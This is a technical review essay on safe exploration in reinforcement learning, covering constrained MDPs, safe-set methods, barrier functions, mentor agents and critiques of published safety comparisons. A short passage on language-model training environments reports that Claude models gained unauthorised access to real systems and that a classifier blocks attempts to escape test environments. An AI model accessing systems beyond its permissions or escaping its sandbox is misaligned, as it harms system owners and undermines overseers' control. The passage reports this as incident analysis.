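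The strictest guarantee is that the agent meets the limit in every episode, including the first. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm that does this for problems with a linear structure. The agent must start with a policy already known to be safe, which somebody has to supply, as with García and Fernández's baseline controller. It estimates reward optimistically and cost pessimistically, and falls back on the safe policy when necessary. The number of fallbacks grows only logarithmically, and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

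### How an average budget permits a rare disaster

In a CMDP, even a guarantee of zero violation limits only the expected cost. Suppose the limit is 10 per episode, and a policy usually incurs no cost but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per episode of causing a disaster with a cost of 100,000. Its expected cost is 10, so an agent could follow it in every episode without violating the limit, even in an episode when the disaster happens.

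Learning the price from experience makes this worse. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If it sees none, it measures an average cost of zero and lowers the price to zero, which encourages more of the same risk. If the disaster does happen, a step size of 0.001 raises the price by about 100. The price then takes about 10,000 cost-free episodes to return to its old level, as though those episodes made up for the damage.

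Kim and colleagues suggest that a designer can rule out an action by setting the limit below the undiscounted cost of taking it once. This works only if the limit is zero. If the limit is 50 and the action costs 100, a policy can still take the action half of the time, because its expected cost is then 50. They mention two stricter limits that they didn't use. One requires the actual total cost to stay within the budget with certainty, and the other requires it to do so with a chosen probability.

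A designer can also give the disaster its own cost signal, which is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise, and limit its expected total to 0.00001 per episode. Minor damage and disasters then have separate budgets, so avoiding one cannot offset causing the other. But the agent would need about 300,000 episodes without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit, unless it already knows something about which actions can cause a disaster.

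## Ruling out actions that have not been shown to be safe

Even with a limit of 0.00001 disasters per episode, an agent that operates right at the limit has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 episodes. That risk may be acceptable for a fleet of cheap robots, but not for a single power plant, because after a disaster there would be no later episodes in which the agent could use what it learned.

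Softmax selection and the equal-harm rule make a harmful action rare but do not rule it out. If the agent takes it with probability p on each visit to a state, the chance of avoiding it for n visits is (1 − p)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. Making p ten times smaller allows only about ten times as many visits for the same total risk. An exploration rate that decreases fast enough, such as an epsilon of 1/t², keeps the total risk bounded but may leave the best action untried.

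Some methods therefore give an action a probability of zero until there is evidence that it is safe. The evidence cannot come from taking the action itself, so it has to come from taking safer actions.

### Safety functions and backup policies

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed an early design of this kind for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. On the icy slope described earlier, the ice is supercritical and the top of the slope is critical.

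Their safety function estimates the lowest single reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed a backup policy. If the estimate is below τ, the agent doesn't take the action. The backup policy also takes over whenever exploration leads to an unknown state, and steers the system back to familiar ground. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can do this. Otherwise, the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data, using

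$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'}\ \min\Bigl[R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Bigr]$$

This resembles the target in Q-learning, but it tracks the lowest future reward instead of the total. It doesn't depend on probabilities, so a one-in-a-million fatal outcome counts as much as a certain one. Under a limit on expected cost, a disaster can be so rare that it barely changes the average.

Hans and colleagues also control the order of exploration. The starting state has level 0, and each new state the agent discovers by exploring gets a level one higher than the state before it. The agent tries every action it considers safe at one level before moving to the next, so the explored area grows outwards gradually.

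They tested the design on a simulated gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step, the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, though it never falls below a small minimum, and the agent can change the fuel level by only 0.05. When the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 1, the reward is about 3.2, far above the threshold of −1. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming reaches 8.9 after six steps and the reward falls to −1.65, so the state was already supercritical. At that fuel level, the agent needed to start cutting while the humming was below about 0.73.

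In two experiments, the agent explored much of the state space without a fatal transition. One experiment used a ready-made backup policy, and the other used a backup policy learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned policy was less safe, so the agent ruled out more actions and explored a smaller area. Both experiments still produced enough data for one learning method to match the optimal policy's average reward of 1.166.

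The turbine model has only two variables and no randomness, which makes predictions from past data unusually reliable. The safety function also gives a single estimate for an untried action, with no measure of how wrong that estimate might be. Hans and colleagues list estimating this error as an open problem.

### Growing a safe set from a known starting point

A Gaussian process provides both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, so it is confident near its measurements and uncertain far from them. If g(x) is a safety function that must stay at or above zero, the agent can define its safe set as

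$$S = \{x : \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \ge 0\}$$

where μ is the estimate, σ its standard deviation and β the width of the confidence interval. The left side of the inequality is the lower confidence bound, the worst value of g that is still plausible. The agent starts with at least one setting that somebody knows to be safe, tests only settings in S, and recalculates S after each test.

Suppose a motor mustn't overheat, and g(x) is its margin, the number of degrees it stays below its temperature limit at speed x. Before any tests, the model gives the margin a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 at every speed. The margins at two speeds d units apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/18), which is 0.95 for a difference of 1 and 0.61 for a difference of 3. A test at speed 10, which is known to be safe, shows a margin of 15 degrees. With β at 2 and no measurement noise, the agent can then test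 any speed up to 12. It tests speed 12 and measures a margin of 10 degrees.

| Speed | Estimate after one test | Lower bound | Estimate after two tests | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 13 | 9.1 | −6.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 6.2 | −12.1 | 3.5 | −5.7 |

The safe set now extends to a speed of about 13.3. It includes speed 13 even though the estimated margin there fell from 9.1 to 6.5, because the standard deviation fell further, from 8.0 to 2.0. The set grew by 2 units after the first test and 1.3 after the second. These increases tend to get smaller near the true limit, where less margin is left to cover the uncertainty.

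Two standard deviations leave a chance of about 2% at each speed that the true margin is below the bound. A guarantee for the whole run needs a wider interval. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a multiplier that for a single unknown function is

$$\beta_N = B + \sigma_n\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_N + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$$

Here σₙ is the measurement noise, γ_N is the most information that N measurements could provide, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail at any point during the run. B limits how complicated the unknown function can be. With B = 2, σₙ = 0.1 and γ_N = 10, the multiplier is 2.53 for a δ of 5% and 2.70 for a δ of one in a million. Doubling B to 4 raises the multiplier at a δ of 5% to 4.53. In this example, requiring much more confidence therefore raises the multiplier only slightly, while the choice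 of B has a large effect. The designer has to choose B before collecting any data.

### From single settings to whole policies

Methods that keep an explicit safe set work for controllers with a few adjustable numbers, but not for neural networks. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids listing the set. The agent learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and estimates the model's uncertainty. It considers a policy safe if the policy's expected cost per episode stays within the limit under every plausible model. Among the safe policies, it runs the one likely to reach the situations the agent knows least about. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward under the same safety condition.

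In the theoretical version, the agent can also use a known safe policy to show that similar policies are safe. If the cost limit is 25 and the known policy's worst plausible cost is 18, the agent can treat as safe any policy whose cost can differ from the known policy's by at most 7. If more data lowers the worst plausible cost to 12, the allowed difference grows to 13. An agent that only pursues reward may never collect this data, because it has no reason to keep trying a safe policy with mediocre reward.

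As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode meets the limit and the agent gets close to the best policy it can reach by safely expanding the set of policies known to be safe. They assume that at least one policy is known to be safe at the start, that the dynamics are smooth and of limited complexity, and that the cost function is known. The limit applies to expected cost, so a policy can meet it and still have a small chance of causing a disaster.

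When the agent used Gaussian processes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, it incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that planned with its best estimate instead of the worst case did incur costs, but ended with a higher reward. As and colleagues used a group of neural networks for tasks with camera images, which are too large for Gaussian processes, and treated disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. On these tasks, the agent still violated limits sometimes, but much less than earlier methods did. It also had 200,000 steps of practice beforehand in which violations weren't counted, on the assumption that this practice would be supervised.

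ActSafe learns in episodes, and the system has to be returned to its starting point after each one. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents SageDynX, which learns during one continuous run. SageDynX also has a stricter safety condition than ActSafe, because the system must stay within its permitted states at every step instead of on average.

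Every SageDynX plan has to end in a known safe region under all plausible models. At least one of those models must also predict that the plan will pass through an informative state. If that prediction is right, the agent collects the informative data. If the agent ends up elsewhere, the difference shows where the model was wrong. The agent can replan before it reaches the safe region, as long as a route back remains.

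Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system stays safe throughout and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. They assume bounded noise and a starting region with a controller that can keep the system inside it under every plausible model. If prediction errors compound, the agent needs a very accurate model before it can show that a long plan is safe. For example, if each error can grow by 20% per step, a new error of 0.01 at every step can add up to 1.87 after 20 steps, compared with 0.2 if errors don't grow.

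They tested SageDynX on simulated car racing and on a drone that had to trace a heart shape. Over ten random seeds, its cumulative regret was about a tenth that of an agent that explored everything first or one that didn't learn.

### When no action is provably safe

These methods fail if the agent starts with so little knowledge that none of its actions has an acceptable worst case. Capone and colleagues' method is designed for this situation and needs no backup controller. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. To stay safe, the agent must limit how fast h falls, and this limit becomes stricter as the agent nears the edge.

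Suppose h is currently allowed to fall by at most 0.5 per second. The agent estimates that control A changes h by −1 ± 0.2 per second, B by −0.4 ± 0.6 and C by 0 ± 2. The worst plausible values are −1.2, −1.0 and −2, so none of the three is provably safe. The agent chooses C, which has the best plausible value (+2), applies it briefly, measures the result and updates its model. Once the worst plausible value of at least one control is within the limit, the agent goes back to choosing only from controls that meet this condition.

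This reverses the zero-probability rule, since the agent takes the control it knows least about when it is closest to danger. It works because a bad control lasts only a moment before the agent can try another. If the system is 1 metre from the edge and its top speed is 10 metres per second, it has at least 0.1 seconds left, which allows 100 attempts at 1,000 measurements per second. The method would not help with a single irreversible decision, such as whether to inject a drug.

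The proof requires a known barrier function, a limit on the system's speed, frequent measurements, and, in every state, some control that would exceed the required rate for h by a margin. (The theorem's inequality for the measurement interval is reversed, as the accompanying text makes clear: shorter intervals are safer.) In simulations with 100,000 measurements per second, the agent found provably safe controls after about 6 seconds of cruise control and 2 seconds of quadcopter flight, and stayed safe in the meantime. At low measurement rates it sometimes failed, though less often than an agent that explored with random controls.

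### Unreachable regions and wrong models

Suppose the motor in the earlier example vibrates and overheats at speeds between 14 and 16 but runs well at 18, where it is also most efficient. Because 18 is far from every tested speed, the model predicts a margin near 0 there with a standard deviation near 10, so the lower bound is close to −20. The agent would have to test 15 or 16 to raise that bound, and those speeds are unsafe, so it never finds the best speed. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A designer who already knows that 18 is safe can add it to the starting set.

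The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions. If the designer assumes that margins change half as fast with speed, the correlation becomes exp(−d²/72). A single test at speed 10 then gives speed 14 a lower bound of 0.03, so the agent can test speed 14 immediately. If the true margin there is −5 degrees, the motor overheats, even though every calculation was correct under the model. Capone and colleagues note that their complexity assumption depends on choosing the right kernel, the function that sets these correlations.

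Such an error can do more damage here than under softmax, where an agent that slightly underestimates a danger may still take the dangerous action only occasionally. An agent expanding its safe set looks for uncertain settings near the boundary, where a wrong model is most likely to classify an unsafe setting as safe.

### An agent that tries everything

An agent could avoid missing good regions by never permanently ruling anything out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in a dangerous enough environment such an agent eventually ends in disaster. Their theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in any environment with computable probabilities, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap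 because of past mistakes still satisfies this standard if nothing it could do there would earn more.

In the proof, an agent tries some sequence of actions n times and then stops. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sequence is tried once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well, so to be optimal in every environment, it has to try the sequence again. The same argument applies after every further attempt. If one of these sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it falls toward zero with more attempts.

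Therefore, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, incapacitation would be a severe loss of ability, like that of a person locked in an empty room. A weaker form of optimality, which only has to hold on average over time, leads to a slightly weaker version of this result.

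The theorem's two main conditions are that the agent does not rule out any computable environment in advance and that the true environment does not offer near-maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call the second condition the "No Heaven" assumption, and the same disaster happens to three existing agents they examine even without it. The result doesn't apply to problems where the agent can always get back to every state, as Singh and colleagues assume. It also gives no time bound, so the disaster could happen within a day or after a billion years.

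The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality, as the safe-set methods do. A Bayesian agent that weighs the value of information against its cost may also give it up. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always earns 0.5, while another earns nothing until an unknown time and 1 afterwards, if that time ever comes. After the second action fails at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it will never earn anything. Trying it again has an expected value of at most 0.455, less than the familiar action's 0.5, so the agent stops exploring, even though it may be wrong about the second action.

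### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step, it either lets a mentor choose the action or takes the action it considers best. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects the mentor's next actions to change its beliefs about the environment and the mentor more. The probability of deferring falls to zero as Mentee has less left to learn. In the long run, Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor, provided that it gives little weight to the very distant future and that its prior beliefs include the mentor's true policy.

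In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor to act in about 7% of steps.

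The mentor acts whenever the agent expects to learn enough from it, whereas the baseline controller in PI-SRL takes over in unfamiliar states. A mentor who can recognise danger could do less and only veto bad actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts, because people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions without being able to identify them as dangerous. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself by taking an action that it wrongly considers best. It may also never discover a good strategy that the mentor wouldn't try.

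### Limits on training environments for language models

Language models that use tools pose a similar problem, because an exploratory command during training can affect real systems if the training environment is connected to them. Nobody can list every dangerous command in advance, but a developer can decide which environments a model trains in. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfiguration left a test environment open to the internet. The incidents happened during evaluations, but Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, which ruled out harmless actions there along with harmful ones. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, while some high-risk environments were still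 waiting for manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI similarly kept many training and evaluation workloads for its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure environments. Besides pausing environments, Anthropic added a classifier to the higher-risk ones, similar to one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs. Its reviews of environments also depend on human judgement, and reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

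## How cost-sensitive and fixed-rate exploration compare in tests

When a cautious agent causes less harm than one that explores at a fixed rate, the difference may come from better settings, a safer starting policy or a different goal rather than from its exploration rule. Several published comparisons don't separate these possible causes.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to tune the baseline, the simpler agent, as carefully as the new method. On the cliff-walking grid, an epsilon-greedy agent that follows the edge path falls about 0.32 times per episode with an epsilon of 0.1, and about 0.03 times with an epsilon of 0.01. A new method that falls a tenth as often as the agent with an epsilon of 0.1 therefore only matches the same agent with an epsilon of 0.01.

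Lowering epsilon reduces harm but also slows learning, so harm alone isn't enough to rank two agents. By that measure, an agent that never moves would rank best. Researchers can run each method at several settings and plot reward against harm to see whether one method earns more reward for the same harm.

Both agents also need the same prior knowledge. Many cautious methods start with a safe policy, a list of forbidden states or a sensor reading that the baseline doesn't use. If only the new method has a safe starting policy, researchers can add a third agent that starts with the same policy but explores at a fixed rate. The difference in results between this agent and the ordinary baseline is the effect of the starting policy, and any further improvement comes from the new method.

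The agents also need equal amounts of interaction, and it matters whether researchers count it in episodes or steps. Suppose one agent crashes after 100 steps in every episode, while another drives for 1,000 steps per episode and crashes at the end of every second one. The first agent crashes twice as often per episode but 20 times as often per step. The total should also include practice before the test, such as the 200,000 steps in which As and colleagues did not count violations.

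Researchers often score agents in separate test episodes where the agents act greedily, so the scores leave out all the harm from exploring. A Q-learning agent on the cliff grid would never fall in such a test, however often it fell during training. But harm after training also matters, because the learned policy can itself be dangerous.

When accidents are rare, comparing the accident rates of two methods takes many episodes. If one method has an accident in 1 of 1,000 episodes and another in 1 of 2,000, each must run for about 24,000 episodes before the expected difference (24 accidents compared with 12) is twice its standard error.

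### A service robot in a changing environment

Tokic, Ertle and colleagues (2012) studied a service robot that starts with no knowledge of its environment. It learns by trial and error to reach a goal at the lowest cost, in a changing environment where some actions have very high costs. They compared the best-case and worst-case performance of several exploration rules, including epsilon-greedy, softmax and VDBE-Softmax. They favour VDBE-Softmax because its exploration parameter is robust to unexpected situations, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the advantage.

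Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, explains that an autonomous robot can't rely entirely on a list of known dangers, because an object it is handling can interact dangerously with something nearby, as when it puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Ertle mainly proposes that the robot anticipate possible situations and rate their risk using rules that designers write beforehand. Since these rules may be incomplete, he also studies how well reinforcement learning copes with unknown hazards, and whether a robot can learn about safety from demonstrations.

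As with PI-SRL, tuning a real robot by trial and error can cause harm, so a robust parameter is useful. Suppose softmax causes 5 accidents at its best temperature and 200 at its worst, while VDBE-Softmax causes 10 at its best setting and 20 at its worst. A designer who can find the best temperature in an accurate simulator should choose softmax, but one who has to guess is safer with VDBE-Softmax.

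A robot with a robust parameter may still take costly actions. VDBE-Softmax doesn't estimate cost, so a good result for it isn't evidence for rules that do. The worst case also depends on which settings the researchers include, as in Tokic's bandit test.

### Forbidden states on a frozen lake

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tested a rule that uses a learned cost. Their safety test is a 1,500-by-1,500 version of Frozen Lake, a standard grid problem where the agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. They added forbidden states, which don't end the episode but earn no reward, and counted each visit to one as a violation. On other tiles, the reward for reaching a new tile grows as the agent gets closer to the goal. The table gives averages over five runs.

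| Exploration rule | Mean reward | Highest reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 210 | 739 | 0.34 |
| Bonus for reaching new states | 267 | 780 | 0.55 |
| Preference for uncertain actions (UCB) | 12,605 | 65,687 | 0.10 |
| ADEU, uncertainty only | 59,865 | 104,487 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, cost only | 7 | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, uncertainty and cost | 19,255 | 85,087 | 0.00 |

The epsilon-greedy agent made much less progress towards the goal than the version of ADEU that uses only uncertainty, yet it had 34 times as many violations per episode. But all three ADEU agents had practised a safe policy for the states next to the forbidden ones. The description of the test includes no such practice for the other agents.

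This practice could explain much of the gap. An untrained agent next to a single forbidden state enters it with probability 0.25 if it picks one of four moves at random. An epsilon-greedy agent with the safe policy and an epsilon of 0.1 would enter it with probability 0.025. The safe policy alone could therefore cut the baseline's violations by a factor of ten early in training.

The baseline's epsilon also matters. If the start and the goal are in opposite corners, as in standard Frozen Lake, the path takes at least 2,998 moves. The chance of following it without a random deviation is practically zero with an epsilon of 0.1, but about 11% with an epsilon of 0.001.

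Comparing the three ADEU agents gives a better measure of the cost term's effect because they share the same safe policy. Adding cost to the uncertainty rule reduced violations from 0.01 per episode to 0.00, but it also reduced the mean reward by 68%. The agent gave up about 4 million points of reward for each violation it avoided, roughly as much as 40 successful crossings earn. This figure is rough because the violation counts are rounded. The trade-off might be reasonable if a violation means an injured person, but not if it means a scratched wheel.

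It is also unclear how much of the harm occurred during learning. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis measured reward in every hundredth episode, with the agent acting greedily, but they don't specify whether the violation counts come from these episodes or from training. If the counts come from the greedy episodes, they measure the safety of the learned policies rather than the safety of exploration.

### A heat pump with a pressure limit

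Unequal knowledge also affects a comparison on an electric vehicle's heat pump. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025), an agent searches for the most efficient setting for cooling the cabin. It chooses how many degrees to cool the refrigerant below its condensing temperature. In the simulated test, the best setting was 24 °C, and settings above 25 °C pushed the pressure past its limit of 21 bar.

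Their method, Safe-ISE, starts at 15 °C, which the designers knew to be safe. It estimates the reward at each setting with a Gaussian process. The agent tries the most uncertain setting among those that might still be the best. If this setting is closer to the pressure limit than any it has tried, the agent moves towards it by

$$\Delta a = \frac{30}{B}$$

where B is a barrier value that rises steeply as the measured pressure approaches the limit. The search stops when B reaches 170, which corresponds to 20 bar. By then, the step has shrunk to about 0.18 °C.

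Garg and colleagues compared Safe-ISE with a random search and with a search that always tried the most uncertain setting.

| Result | Safe-ISE | Random | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within the pressure limit | Yes | No | No |
| Number of experiments | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| Time in hours | 1.5 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| Distance from the best setting | 0.3 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C |

All three methods started at the same setting, used the same kind of statistical model and stopped under similar conditions, but the baselines ignored the pressure reading and could choose any setting from 3 to 40 °C. About 40% of that range is unsafe, so a search that tries 24 random settings should exceed the limit about ten times. Safe-ISE also searched a smaller range, which may account for part of the time it saved.

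A simple sweep that used the pressure reading might have done nearly as well as Safe-ISE. Starting at 15 °C, an agent could raise the setting one degree at a time until the pressure passed 20 bar, then try the lower settings down to 3 °C. On the simulated system, it would stop raising the setting at 24 °C, which is the best setting and keeps the pressure within the 21-bar limit. The sweep would need 22 experiments, four more than Safe-ISE, and would take far longer with several settings to adjust at once.

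Garg and colleagues also ran Safe-ISE, but not the baselines, on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, with pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar. It stayed within both limits and found settings whose reward was within 2% of the best. The best setting was 14.4 °C, and neither limit ruled out settings below roughly 21 °C, so the agent could find it without going near either limit.

### A rally car that starts slowly

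The best settings can't always be this far from danger, because a fast car has to drive close to its limits. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive outdoors as fast as possible and counted crashes and rollovers during training. Their baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that, like softmax, balances reward against the entropy of the agent's choices.

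RACER changes both the goal and the exploration schedule. The car maximises the CVaR of its total reward, which is the average of its worst outcomes, instead of the overall average. RACER combines several critics' estimates of the distribution of total reward into one. Suppose four critics predict a reward of 100 with certainty, and a fifth predicts a 20% chance of a crash that reduces the reward to 0. The combined chance of a crash is 4%, so the average reward is 96, but the average of the worst tenth of outcomes is only 60. One critic's prediction of a possible crash can therefore make the car drive cautiously.

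The exploration schedule is an adjustable speed limit. If the lower and upper limits are v⁻ and v⁺, RACER converts a requested speed a into

$$\eta\tanh\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\right)+\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac{v^+ + v^-}{2},\quad \eta=\frac{v^+ - v^-}{2}$$

When the car's speed is limited to between 0 and 2 metres per second, a requested speed of 3 becomes 1.96 and a requested speed of 1.2 stays at about 1.2. If the upper limit rises to 4, the first becomes 2.92 and the second hardly changes, so the car can keep using what it learned at low speed.

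RACER raises the upper limit only while doing so improves the estimated CVaR. It also trains the critics to give uncertain estimates for actions beyond the limit, which the car has not tried. This uncertainty lowers the estimated CVaR of those actions and keeps the limit from rising too quickly.

On a figure-eight course, the SAC car failed four times during training, twice at more than 2 metres per second. The RACER car failed twice, both times at lower speeds, and ended up 14% faster (3.32 metres per second compared with 2.92). According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures by more than half, but four to two is exactly half. The failure counts are also too small to prove much. If both cars were equally likely to fail, RACER would have had two or fewer of the six failures about 34% of the time.

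Stachowicz and Levine's simulations provide much better evidence. They trained each agent five times for 250,000 steps and counted every failure during training. Two tasks were off-road driving on flat and bumpy ground, and in the third, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run without tipping over. The table leaves out several other methods they tested.

| Agent | Failures, flat | Failures, bumpy | Failures, cheetah | Final speed, flat (m/s) |
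|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 | 5.87 |
| SAC with a price on failure | 273 | 315 | 80 | 5.93 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 152 | 26 | 6.92 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 | 6.10 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 | 6.81 |

Most of the improvement came from the changed objective and the new critics. On flat ground, these changes alone reduced failures from 287 to 108, and adding the adaptive limits reduced them to 69. The limits therefore account for about 18% of the total reduction on flat ground, 20% on bumpy ground and 11% in the cheetah task. Their effect was larger relative to the failures that remained after the other changes, about a third of which they removed in both driving tasks. The simulations did not test SAC with adaptive limits. The limits might have helped SAC more because it had more failures to avoid.

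The limits also require the designer to know in advance that low speeds are safe. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that not every task has such a safe range of actions. For example, a very slow car on a busy motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps up with traffic.

The more cautious agent ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that it learned more accurate values because it failed less often, and failures produce extreme outcomes that distort an ordinary critic's estimates. Counting only the worst 10% of outcomes in the objective made the car both faster and safer than maximising the average, but too much caution slowed it, and performance dropped sharply when the objective counted only the worst 5% or fewer.

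The paper also says that RACER had far fewer violations than all the baselines, but in the cheetah task, a method that plans with a learned model averaged about one failure, compared with 11 for RACER. The paper lists the same speed for both, 9.61 ± 1.17, which looks like a copying error.

### Where simple baselines do as well

Adding a Lagrangian penalty for failure to SAC made little difference in the driving simulations. On flat ground, failures fell from 287 to 273, well within the variation between runs. On bumpy ground, WCSAC, a risk-averse method with a Gaussian critic like Yang's simpler one, had 445 failures, compared with 363 for ordinary SAC.

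A safety critic that rejected actions with a high estimated probability of failure did somewhat better, with 245 failures on flat ground. Its designers recommended training it beforehand on unsafe data, but the agents in this test had no such data, which kept their knowledge equal.

Fixed-rate exploration also did well in some of Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis's robot simulations. All the agents use TD3, a standard method for continuous control. One adds random noise with a fixed spread. The two versions of ADEU vary the spread with the novelty of the state or with the disagreement between critics. The table gives the average reward over 15 runs, measured in greedy test episodes throughout training.

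| Task | Fixed spread | ADEU, novelty | ADEU, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 564 | 745 | 413 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 293 |
| Swimmer | 40 | 52 | 36 |
| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | 1,134 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 512 |
| Humanoid standup | 61,511 | 73,895 | 72,978 |

The novelty version beat fixed noise on all six tasks, but the disagreement version did worse than fixed noise on three. On every task, fixed noise also beat an agent that received a reward bonus for novelty, though only by one point on Humanoid. On these tasks, how an agent measured and used uncertainty mattered more than whether it used uncertainty at all.

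The agents started with the same knowledge, so this comparison is fairer than the one on the frozen lake. But the fixed spread was apparently 0.2, whereas the function in ADEU keeps the spread between 0.1 and 0.2, so the adaptive agents always explored less than the fixed one. Some of their advantage could come from having less noise overall. A baseline with a fixed spread of 0.15 would have tested this. The results also don't show failures separately from reward.

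Newer tests don't all measure harm in the same way. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) tests an agent on a 4-by-4 Frozen Lake with a risky shortcut between two holes. The agent adjusts over time how cautiously it judges actions with uncertain effects. It had lower regret than Continuing PSRL, a baseline that explores by acting on randomly sampled models of the environment. But a fall adds to regret only through lost reward, so an agent could have low regret despite several early falls.

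*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports that its method, SOOPER, outperformed the best existing methods on standard safety benchmarks and also worked on real hardware. As the title suggests, the method relies on policies that exist before the agent starts exploring. A test would have to give the same policies to a fixed-rate agent to separate their effect from that of the exploration method.

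### What accounts for the differences

The table shows how much harm each of the main comparisons found and what, besides luck, could explain the difference.

| Comparison | Harm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Service robot: VDBE-Softmax and fixed-parameter rules | No figures in the abstract | Less sensitivity to the exploration parameter; no cost estimate |
| Frozen lake: epsilon-greedy and ADEU with cost | 0.34 and 0.00 violations per episode | Safe policy learned beforehand, plus the exploration rule |
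| Frozen lake: ADEU without and with cost | 0.01 and 0.00 violations per episode | The exploration rule, with 68% less reward |
| Heat pump: random search and Safe-ISE | Limit exceeded and not exceeded | Use of the pressure reading to limit the search |
| Real rally car: SAC and RACER | 4 and 2 failures | Changed objective, new critics and speed limits |
| Simulated driving on flat ground: RACER without and with adaptive limits | 108 and 69 failures | The exploration schedule, plus knowledge that low speeds are safe |

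The tests that compare ADEU with and without a cost term, and RACER with and without adaptive limits, come closest to changing only the exploration rule. The adaptive limits reduced RACER's failures with almost no loss of speed, while ADEU lost most of its reward when the cost term was added.

RACER's speed limit may help the car because estimates of risk determine when the limit rises, or simply because the car starts slowly. Stachowicz and Levine could test this by raising another car's speed limit at the same average pace on a fixed timetable. If that car failed just as rarely, using risk estimates to time the increases would have no added benefit.
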